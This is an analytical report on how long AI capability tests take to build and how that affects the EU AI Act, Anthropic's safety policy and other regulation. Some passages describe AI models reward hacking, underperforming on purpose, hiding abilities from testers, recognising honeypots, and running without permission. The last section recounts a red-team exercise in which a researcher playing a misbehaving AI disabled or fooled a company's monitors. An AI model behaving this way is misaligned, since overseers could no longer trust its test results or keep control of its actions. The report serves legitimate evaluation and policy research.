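Anthropic has a good case that its first policy was too rigid. It wrote the thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them, and a fixed rule tied to a faulty test can force a bad decision. Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined ASL-4 so loosely that compliance was easy, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The new risk reports have given METR something specific to criticise, and Anthropic gave METR the access it needed to do so.

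But several of the changes removed obstacles to releasing models. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, doubled the interval between routine tests and replaced the commitment to pause with a more flexible process. In May 2024, it had written that clear commitments set in advance help a company resist pressure to relax its standards. That pressure probably did not ease as Anthropic grew and prepared to sell shares to the public.

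The history supports both readings, and the feasibility of the safeguards seems to explain much of the difference. In biology, Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger, so it applied the protections it could manage. In automated research, it also lacked a decisive test, but the stronger safeguards were undefined or possibly unachievable, and it relied on staff judgement and then rewrote the policy. It didn't ignore the problem, since it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but that is a much weaker response than a pause.

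A policy could let a company replace a saturated test with other evidence, such as a staff survey or an outside inquiry, but require it to act as if the model had crossed the threshold until the new evidence showed otherwise. Anthropic's policy had a rule like this in 2024. For automated research, such a rule would work only if the company could put the necessary safeguards in place or was willing to stop without them.

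## Legal deadlines that depend on unfinished tests

Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy whenever it finds that its tests don't work, but changing a law takes longer. The European Union took about eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, to postpone some of the deadlines in its AI Act, and it published the change nine days before the first of them.

The postponed rules, whose technical standards were running late, mostly concern how companies manage AI products in areas such as hiring and education. The rules on the most powerful models depend on tests of dangerous abilities, and they took effect on schedule even though many of those tests were unfinished. The postponement is therefore not proof that nobody can test AI well enough to regulate it.

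### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement (listed in Annex III) or built into products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I). It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task), such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable of these count as having "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers.

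EU governments gave the AI Act final approval in May 2024. The main dates since then come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is due |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
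| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the final Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models; original date for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply; original date for Annex I systems |
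| 2 December 2027 | New date for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for Annex I systems |

Developers of general-purpose models were supposed to have the Code three months before their duties began, but it came ten weeks late, leaving them 23 days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the voluntary Code, while Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

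Companies with high-risk systems were waiting for harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

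The Commission originally asked for these standards by April 2025. In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and a schedule that was tight from the start. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in memory and had to reach a consensus. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

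In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, a draft standard could skip the formal vote if it got a positive result in its public consultation. Any comments would be left for the next version. This saved time but meant publishing standards with some known criticisms unanswered.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, and its legal effect to 14 October, ten weeks after that deadline. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply before they could rely on the standard.

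The European Commission's Omnibus proposal would have started the high-risk duties when standards or other support tools became available, with a final date in case they were late. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates instead, 16 months later than planned for Annex III systems and 12 months later for Annex I systems. Fixed dates make planning easier, but companies will face the same problem again if the remaining standards are late. Tying the start date to the standards avoids this, but without a final date, slow standard-writing could delay the duties indefinitely.

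### What each delay is evidence for

Standards for high-risk systems are mostly about process. A quality management standard covers things like who is responsible for checking a product and what records the company keeps. Some standards deal with accuracy and robustness, which is closer to testing, but none of the standards requires anyone to test whether a model can help build a weapon.

The late standards are good evidence that lawmakers underestimated the technical groundwork their deadlines required. The final text of the Omnibus, published by the Council of the EU, mentions the delayed preparation of standards in its second introductory paragraph. But the delay is weak evidence of how long a capability test takes, because the standards committee spent much of its time reaching agreement and didn't have to time experts on tasks or repair broken ones.

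Late standards weren't the only cause of the 16-month delay. In its proposal, the Commission also mentioned missing guidance and delays in appointing national authorities and the bodies that check products. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, a year after the deadline for appointing authorities, only a limited number of countries had told the Commission who their contact points were. It also describes the Omnibus as part of a political push for competitiveness. Some of the 16 months might have been added even if the standards had been on time.

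The Code's ten-week delay mainly shows that negotiating a long document with many parties is slow. The delay didn't lead the EU to postpone the duties on general-purpose models. More useful evidence about capability tests comes from what the rules on those models leave open and what the regulator had ready when enforcement began.

### Rules on powerful models without a named test

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Apollo complained in November 2024 that nobody had said what these were. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still doesn't name a benchmark.

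The law can operate without finished tests because Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can change that threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that don't need the full legislative procedure. It can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. Its guidance lists possible grounds for doing so, including the model's tested abilities, its number of users and the tools it can access.

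Article 51 only determines which developers have the extra duties. Those who sign the Code then have to decide whether their model's risks are acceptable, which they can't judge from the amount of training. They need tests that show what the model can do, and the Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators. The Code lets a developer go ahead without them if it searches early and finds none, so its drafters apparently expected a shortage.

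The Code also says that outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't define these levels. In their interpretation, best practice lets evaluators question the model and see its answers, while the most innovative level also lets them examine its internal workings. A company could therefore offer very little access and still argue that it had followed the Code.

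### What the AI Office has bought and built

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. To use these powers well, the office needs tests that it or someone else has built.

In 2025 it sought contractors through a tender worth €9.08 million, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* gives the amounts for four of the six lots. The final contracts may differ from these tender amounts.

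| Lot | Amount in the tender |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattack | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Sociotechnical risks, and software for testing agents (two lots) | €2.28 million together, by subtraction |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice covers nearly every step of a safety evaluation. For each risk, the contractor runs workshops with the AI Office to produce threat models and thresholds, then develops new tests that stay private to the Commission. The contractor also adds existing public tests to the same framework, writes a standard procedure for assessing risk, and carries out red-teaming or uplift studies on request.

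*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced on 2 February 2026 that FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, had won the first lot. FAR.AI leads a group that will work on it for three years. SecureBio, a member that specialises in biological threats, will develop tests (SecureBio, 2026).

Enforcement began exactly six months after that announcement. On the worked schedule, a suite started that day would have been ready between late August 2026 and May 2027. The schedule is for tests of automated AI research, and biology tests have their own obstacles, but the comparison suggests that the AI Office ordered its private tests too late to have them when enforcement began. Existing public tests could fill some of the gap.

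The funding is also modest. The first lot has €1.8 million to cover four kinds of weapon for three years, and the Cambridge biology trial alone cost roughly that much.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. METR's 11-week inquiry at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people, so 36 people could run 14 such inquiries at once if they had no other work and the companies cooperated. This estimate also assumes that they would work as quickly as METR's staff, who had years of experience with this kind of measurement.

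In July 2026 the European Commission acknowledged an urgent need for more evaluation expertise inside the EU, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are elsewhere (*Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commission plans to fund an EU evaluation capacity in 2027 and has yet to propose criteria for who counts as a qualified evaluator under the Code. A separate testing platform is due by the end of 2026, but the Commission will use it to find out how well AI can help defend networks, not to check whether models comply with the Act.

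The AI Office's first enforcement step, in August 2026, was to ask companies for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some of the questions were about security, monitoring and independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

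*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Such questions are a sensible start for a regulator without finished tests, because companies have to answer them even if the regulator can't measure anything. But the regulator then depends on the companies' own accounts. An open letter that Uuk summarises criticises the whole system for this and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' evaluation results.

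### The United States and the United Kingdom

American and British rules depend much less on a finished test. The main US federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the government created from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the September 2026 White House commitments didn't create a legal duty either.

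California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which have to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a new model. These requirements depend on the developer having some kind of test, but the developer can choose it, and the law doesn't set a pass mark.

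New York came closer to requiring a test that doesn't exist. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have needed evidence that its model's risk was low enough, which is hard to get from current tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that replaced the ban with disclosure requirements similar to California's. The requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

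In the UK, AISI tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power itself to demand a model or block a release. It could therefore spend five months building Zero Energy without any law depending on when it finished. But a developer can refuse to take part or allow too little time for testing.

These governments also depend on some of the same specialists. SecureBio describes its EU work as its second major government contract for biological threat evaluations, after one from CAISI. Sharing a contractor could help the two governments use comparable tests, but a third government with a similar deadline might have to wait for the same people.

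The shortage extends beyond the EU. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation and compliance checking. Governments seem to find it easier to set up an office than to develop working tests for it to use.

### How a short estimate damages a timetable

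If lawmakers assume that a test will take six months and it takes 15, the law can go wrong in several ways.

| Result | How it comes about | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A duty begins without an accepted way to measure compliance | The date arrives before the test does, and nobody moves it | Has happened with the EU's rules on general-purpose models |
| Weak tests become the standard | The regulator adopts whatever is available, and companies build their procedures around it | Predicted for capability tests |
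| The deadline slips | Lawmakers postpone the duty because companies can't tell how to comply | Has happened with the EU's high-risk rules |
| A disputed result ends in court | The regulator acts on a test whose faults the company can demonstrate | Predicted |

The prediction about weak tests comes partly from Apollo. It is plausible because of the tender's plan to bring public tests into the AI Office's framework, although the office also ordered private ones. Once a regulator has several years of comparable scores from one test, everyone also has a reason to keep using that test after it should be replaced.

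Under deadline pressure, CEN and CENELEC allowed a standard to be published before anyone had addressed the consultation comments. The next version can correct faults in a process standard with fairly little harm done. But if a capability test goes into use with similar faults, a dangerous model could pass before the test is corrected.

A court case becomes more likely when a lot of money is at stake. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion, and can order it to withdraw the model. A company facing those penalties could afford to have engineers examine every task in the test the Commission relied on. If the test had as many broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro, the company would have a strong defence.

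The Commission's publicly known steps against developers of general-purpose models have been requests for information, so there may be no test result to dispute yet. California's penalties, at up to $1 million per violation, also give companies less reason to sue. The first serious dispute could well come from a company that wants to avoid the EU's rules. The Act lets a developer above the training threshold argue that its model is an exception and doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission would then have to judge whether the developer's tests prove that claim.

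### Waiting for better evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

The case for waiting is strongest for the high-risk rules. The Commission argued that starting them without standards would raise costs for companies and public authorities and slow innovation. A bank or hospital that guessed at the requirements might have to redo the work a year later. Postponement will leave people without the new protections for longer, but the extra 16 months should give them better rules.

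It is much less clear that waiting helps with dangerous abilities. At METR's latest growth rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 22-fold in 16 months. A government that postponed its rules for that long would get better tests of today's models, but by then it would have to regulate far more capable ones, and it could keep postponing for the same reason.

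Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wants the Commission to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and act before a major incident. SaferAI is part of the group the AI Office hired to work on weapons risks, so it has an interest in active enforcement. Still, the office can demand documents and question companies now, without a finished benchmark.

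### Acting on training compute

A government that doesn't want to wait has to base its rules on something simpler than a capability test. The EU and California both use training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the EU's threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would be just over. A developer can therefore work out before training starts whether the rules will apply, which no test of a finished model can offer.

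However, the number is a poor measure of what the model can do. The two models in this example would probably be almost equally capable, yet the law presumes that only one of them has systemic risk. A smaller model trained mainly on biological data might be more useful than either of them to someone building a weapon.

The threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁵ calculations today would take 10²⁵, the threshold, after 16 months and less after that. Meanwhile, companies with bigger budgets would train many ordinary models with more compute than the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, but to choose a good one it needs capability tests that show which abilities appear at which level of compute.

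Models can now also use more computing power to work through a question before answering. Bengio and colleagues report that this has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Training compute does not include this extra computing power, so the same rules could apply to a model even as it becomes more dangerous by using more computing power for each answer.

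Compute is probably still the best way for a regulator to decide which companies to look at first, but it is a poor measure of whether a particular model is safe to release.

### Disclosure and default safeguards

Disclosure duties, like those in California, require a company to publish or report what it knows. They can start immediately and adapt as tests improve, because the law doesn't have to name a test. They also give outsiders something to check, as Anthropic's risk reports did for METR.

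The main fault of disclosure is that the company chooses what to measure and how to describe the results, which was METR's complaint about the public version of Anthropic's August report. Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from releasing a model it has described as dangerous.

A company may also simply not comply. Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 AI companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. These summaries don't require capability tests. Some of the companies may have had more time to comply because their models were older, but the case suggests that even a simple duty needs a regulator to follow up on it.

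Someone also has to receive incident reports and act on them. In the 24-country review, fewer than 30% of countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

With default safeguards, a developer has to protect a powerful model as if it were dangerous until the developer can show that it isn't. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Claude Opus 4, and a law could make it compulsory above some level of training compute. A late test would then mainly burden the developer, who would have a strong reason to help pay for a better one.

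This approach works only if effective safeguards exist. Filters for dangerous biology questions exist, but the protection against the most capable states that Anthropic's old policy called for does not. Safeguards are also hard to enforce on a model that anyone can download, because users can remove them. The regulator still has to test the safeguards, although trying to get around a filter may be quicker than measuring everything the model can do.

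Safeguards can also keep useful abilities from people who need them. Some companies limit access to models that are good at hacking, and the European Commission complains that the criteria for getting access are often unclear. It worries that European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure may not get these models in time to protect their systems. A rule requiring such limits for every powerful model would make this problem worse unless it also gave defenders a quick way to apply for access.

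A law can combine these measures to offset some of the weaknesses of each. It can use training compute to determine which developers are covered, require disclosure to give the regulator evidence, and apply default safeguards until a test is good enough to show that a model doesn't need them. The EU has much of this, but the Code lets developers make the first judgement about whether their risks are acceptable. If the test for a risk isn't ready, a developer can still conclude from weaker evidence that the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office has to find the fault in that conclusion afterwards.

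## What money and better tools would shorten

A government that doesn't want to rely on a developer's judgement could pay to have the missing tests built sooner. Whether this works depends on what is delaying each stage.

| Stage in the worked schedule | Would more money shorten it? | Would better software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and task designs | A little, because few people know the field well enough | Hardly |
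| Writing tasks and scoring | Yes, if the team can find more writers | Yes, where a program can check the answers |
| Checks and pilots | Yes, because more people can try tasks at once | Partly, by finding some faults earlier |
| Recruiting people for timing | Yes, but the test would usually finish no sooner | Hardly |
| Timing people | Yes, because more people can work at once | No, unless estimates replace measured times |
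| Repairs and repeat timings | Partly | Partly |
| Running the test | Hardly | Yes, if fewer runs break down |
| Interpreting and reporting | A little | Partly, by searching the logs |

Doubling the budget for running the test would cost between $33,000 and $86,000 more. If that halved the time for this stage, it would save half a week in the low case and one week in the high case. This estimate is generous, because testers already run many attempts at once and lose most of their time to breakdowns and review.

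Suppose the team doubled the number of people it times from 20 to 40, and the number checking tasks from 10 to 20. Checks and pilots would take 1 to 4 weeks instead of 2 to 8, and timing would take 4 to 8 weeks instead of 8 to 16. In the high case, repeat timings would also finish about a week sooner.

| Version of the schedule | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 weeks | 66 weeks |
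| Double the budget for running the test | 28.5 weeks | 65 weeks |
| Double the participants and reviewers | 24 weeks | 53 weeks |

Hiring the extra people saves at least ten times as many weeks and probably costs less. The total working hours stay the same, so the main added expense is recruitment, at roughly $24,000 to $48,000. Finding twice as many people might take twice as long, but the team can recruit them while others write the tasks.

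A faster build also gives models less time to improve before the test is ready. At METR's latest growth rate, the leading model's time horizon when the test is finished would be about 20% shorter in the low case and 44% shorter in the high case.

The savings soon shrink, though. With 100 people for timing and 50 for checks, the work would still take 21 to 46 weeks, even if recruitment somehow kept pace. Hiring more writers has a similar problem. In the low case with the doubled pool, ten writers instead of five would finish the tasks five weeks earlier, but the suite would be ready only three weeks earlier because work would be held up until the recruits were available.

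### Evaluation software and shared data

METR's switch from Vivaria, which it built itself in 2023, to AISI's Inspect is a good example of what shared software can do. To check that the switch didn't change the scores, METR ran three models on its new task suite in both systems. The estimated time horizons differed by at most three minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

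The comparison of five models on the old suite gave slightly less consistent results. Average scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher in Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks. Switching to Inspect therefore had little effect on the measurements, although METR had to make eight comparisons to establish that. METR does not say how many working hours Inspect saves.

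METR has also released software for others to use. In February 2024 it published the Task Standard, a common format for defining tasks, so that groups can run each other's tasks. Its newer platform, Hawk, runs evaluations at very large scale in the cloud. METR says that by June 2026 Hawk's outside users included at least one government unit. A new evaluator that starts with Inspect and Hawk can skip months of engineering that METR had to do, but it still needs tasks to run.

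Shared results can save work too. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code, so ErnestScribbler could reanalyse its time horizons without paying for any runs or timings. METR's MALT dataset contains agent transcripts manually reviewed for behaviour that undermines a test, such as reward hacking or deliberate underperformance. Testers building an automatic cheating detector can start from these instead of labelling thousands of pages. Sharing works best if everyone records the same details in the same format. The STREAM reporting standard covers some of this for chemical and biological tests.

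Statistical methods that pick a small, informative set of tasks save less than their reputation suggests, at least for long agent tasks. The 300 runs in the worked schedule cost $15,000 to $50,000. Cutting the number of runs by a factor of 3.5, the best result so far for agent benchmarks, would save 1% to 1.5% of the total budget. The savings would be much larger if people also had fewer tasks to attempt. Timing them on 25 tasks instead of 50 would take 1,600 hours rather than 3,200. But long tasks are already scarce, so most test builders would probably be reluctant to discard half of theirs.

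METR is also working on software to make dangerous tests safer. A September 2026 research note, listed by METR, describes a monitor that can block individual actions by a model during a test. The note sets out the conditions for the monitor to work and where evidence is still missing. A reliable monitor could spare testers some of the checking that Anthropic had to do after 141,000 hacking runs.

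### Tests written by AI

If models could write good tests, evaluators could keep up with them. The most direct evidence is METR's November 2026 update, in which staff found no use for any of the evaluations models designed.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised. According to Newsroom America's summary of the article, reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. It may take months of use to find out whether an evaluation is any good.

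METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline, so this could change soon. But a borderline design doesn't save much time, because an expert still has to work out whether it is worth building.

Models are already more useful once people have decided what to test. *STAGE-Claw* used a model to write 40 assistant tasks at one to two hours each. If models could halve the writing stage in the worked schedule, that stage would be 5 to 10 weeks shorter. Nobody has shown this for 32-hour tasks, and people would still have to check that the tasks could be solved and measured the right thing.

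Testers can also build long tasks from existing software with little work. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The testers don't need to invent the task, and the original program shows what the copy should do. But models are already good at this sort of work. In April 2026 METR reported that agents could finish some tasks that would take a person weeks, including recreating a 16,000-line program.

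Automatic scoring can be less accurate. In March, METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A team that saves weeks by automating all its scoring may therefore measure something easier than the work it cares about.

AI agents may be more helpful for inspecting tests. In another METR project, agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests for signs that would help a model tell them apart. Recent models are increasingly able to do so, often because the environment looks fake or the task is obviously a honeypot. A test builder could use such agents to find these signs before using a test, though newer models would probably notice signs the agents missed.

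### Who has paid for evaluations

Funders have put very different amounts into this work.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | 2023 | £100 million | Starting the taskforce that became AISI |
| US Congress | 2024 | Up to $10 million | Starting the US AI Safety Institute |
| Anthropic | From July 2024 | No total announced | New evaluations by outside organisations |
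| Open Philanthropy | Applications until April 2025 | $0.2–5 million per grant | Evaluation projects |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | €9.08 million | Threat models, tests and software |
| METR's donors | About February to August 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | METR's research and evaluations |

British funding has produced the clearest results. AISI built Inspect, which other evaluators now use, and the Zero Energy range. Its initial budget was more than ten times the American one, although the two budgets covered different periods. The results of Anthropic's and Open Philanthropy's programmes are much harder to judge from outside. Open Philanthropy's smallest grants would pay for a fifth of the suite in the worked schedule's low case, and its largest would pay for two suites in the high case.

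METR no longer seems short of money. The $71 million it announced in August 2026 would pay for 29 suites like the one in the schedule, at $2.4 million each, but METR also plans to use it to study automated AI research, test monitoring systems, assess companies' risks and investigate incidents. METR still gives limited capacity as a reason for gaps in its time-horizon measurements.

Between March and June, METR used some of its funding to hire researchers and an experienced chief operating officer, and to give full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors. New staff take time to learn the work, so a large donation in August may not produce many more finished tests before the following year.

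### Paying for building as well as running

An evaluator that charges only for running its tests will struggle to recover the cost of building them. In the worked schedule, running the test on one model and interpreting the results costs $69,000 to $158,000. The work before that costs about $0.95 million to $2.25 million. If the suite lasts for five models, recovering that cost would add $190,000 to $450,000 to each customer's bill. If models outgrow it after two, the added charge would be between $475,000 and $1.1 million.

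The evaluator can't know how many models the suite will work for, and a company has little reason to pay generously for a test that might delay its own product. Grants and government contracts can solve this by covering the cost of building the suite before anyone knows which models will need it. They also reduce the evaluator's need to please any one company.

Competition makes the problem worse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, argue that companies racing to release first will want testing to be short and predictable. In their simulation, companies invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as competition grows. The early tests remain accurate until models move beyond them, after which estimates of danger quickly become far too low. A funder that saw good results in the early years might easily conclude that it could spend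 less.

They also point out that companies compete to look safe after a release. This may encourage tests of risks that shrink as models improve, rather than of dangerous abilities that grow.

Evaluators have tried to improve the terms on which they work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard that METR staff contributed to. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A common standard could save weeks of negotiation before each test and make it easier to see when a company offers less than others. It can't make a company accept the terms, and it doesn't pay for any tests.

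### Dividing money between near and distant dangers

A funder also has to decide whether to pay for tests of abilities that AI systems nearly have now or of much more dangerous ones that may be years away. Bova and colleagues modeled this choice mathematically, placing all dangers on a single scale and giving the tests at each level a detection rate. They estimate a system's danger as the highest level that any test has detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

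Suppose a system has passed a danger threshold. If the detection rate *k* is constant and the system is a distance *d* beyond the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

*P*(missed) = e^(−*k* × *d*)

When the rate changes along the way, the exponent adds up *k* × *d* for each stretch.

In their example, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. A weak set of tests detects the crossing at a rate of 0.5 per level. By the time a system reaches level 10, the chance that these tests have missed the crossing is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. If the evaluators run out of money and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the chance rises to e^(−0.9), or 41%. A stronger set, with a rate of 2 up to level 6, would miss the crossing only 9% of the time despite the same drop. But if the threshold is above the level where the rate drops, both sets have a more than 80% chance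 of missing it.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting each period's budget between tests near the current frontier and tests at and beyond the threshold. If all of it went to the second kind, nobody would see models getting closer to the threshold, and a government might cut funding just before it was needed. Testing only near the current frontier lets past estimates of danger determine what gets tested, and if those estimates are too low, the errors build up. The researchers also recommend starting early, since a late start leaves less time to build the tests and less information about where to aim them.

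The model doesn't give the right split, and its numbers are only illustrative. Bova and colleagues say the detection rates of real tests are difficult to work out. They also assume that a given amount of money buys about the same detection rate at any level of danger, which is probably too optimistic for tests that need human timings.

For example, the 3,200 hours of timing in the worked schedule could be split equally between 32-hour tasks and 128-hour tasks, which are two doublings harder. With two people per task, half the hours would cover 25 of the shorter tasks but only six of the longer ones. Six tasks are too few for a precise score, but they could still be worth having, because if a model starts to pass them, that is a sign that the 25 shorter tasks will soon be too easy.

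### Whether more people and time can close the gap

METR's work partly supports Apollo's claim that more people, time and money could close the evals gap. In March 2026, Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra doubted that her METR colleagues could keep building tasks that were hard enough. By November they had done so, but mostly with estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The extra effort therefore raised the ceiling on what METR could measure, but made it less certain what that ceiling means.

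Some studies of people take a minimum amount of time, however much a funder spends. The Cambridge biology trial could have reached the 900 or so participants it needed by using six laboratories at once, for around $11 million. The laboratory work would still have taken eight weeks, because each novice needs that long to learn the techniques and repeat failed experiments.

Evaluators can sometimes use existing records or a survey instead of a slow study. In February 2026, METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code to see whether the transcripts could set an upper limit on how much AI sped up their work. In May it published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Neither method requires persuading people to work without AI, but METR gives reasons to doubt the size of the survey's figures.

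A deeper objection is that resources explain only part of the gap. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In one cyber benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

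They argue that more effort does help against human misuse. Testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Staying ahead requires the company to keep the model's weights secure. Once anyone can download them, a well-funded attacker has the same tools as the testers and unlimited time.

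The argument is much stronger for a model that might act against its developers. Such a model could use abilities that testers had failed to draw out, or deliberately hide abilities from them. Further training can force a model to show a known skill, but testers can't train it to reveal a kind of attack they have never seen. Honeypots have a similar limit, since a model that ignores one may have recognised it as a test. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt the assumption behind company policies with early-warning tests, that a weaker warning ability will always appear before the dangerous one.

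Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, but regulators rarely have proof. Failure after months of serious elicitation is still stronger evidence than failure after an afternoon, although nobody can say exactly how much stronger.

Evaluators can also show that a risk is limited without showing that a model lacks an ability. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start running without permission, but couldn't keep a large operation hidden from an active investigation. It based this on tests of ability and evidence about the models' behaviour and the companies' monitoring. It expected the conclusion to become less certain within months.

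Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. The exercise took one person less time than the shortest time the worked schedule allows for people, and it depended mainly on Anthropic's permission.
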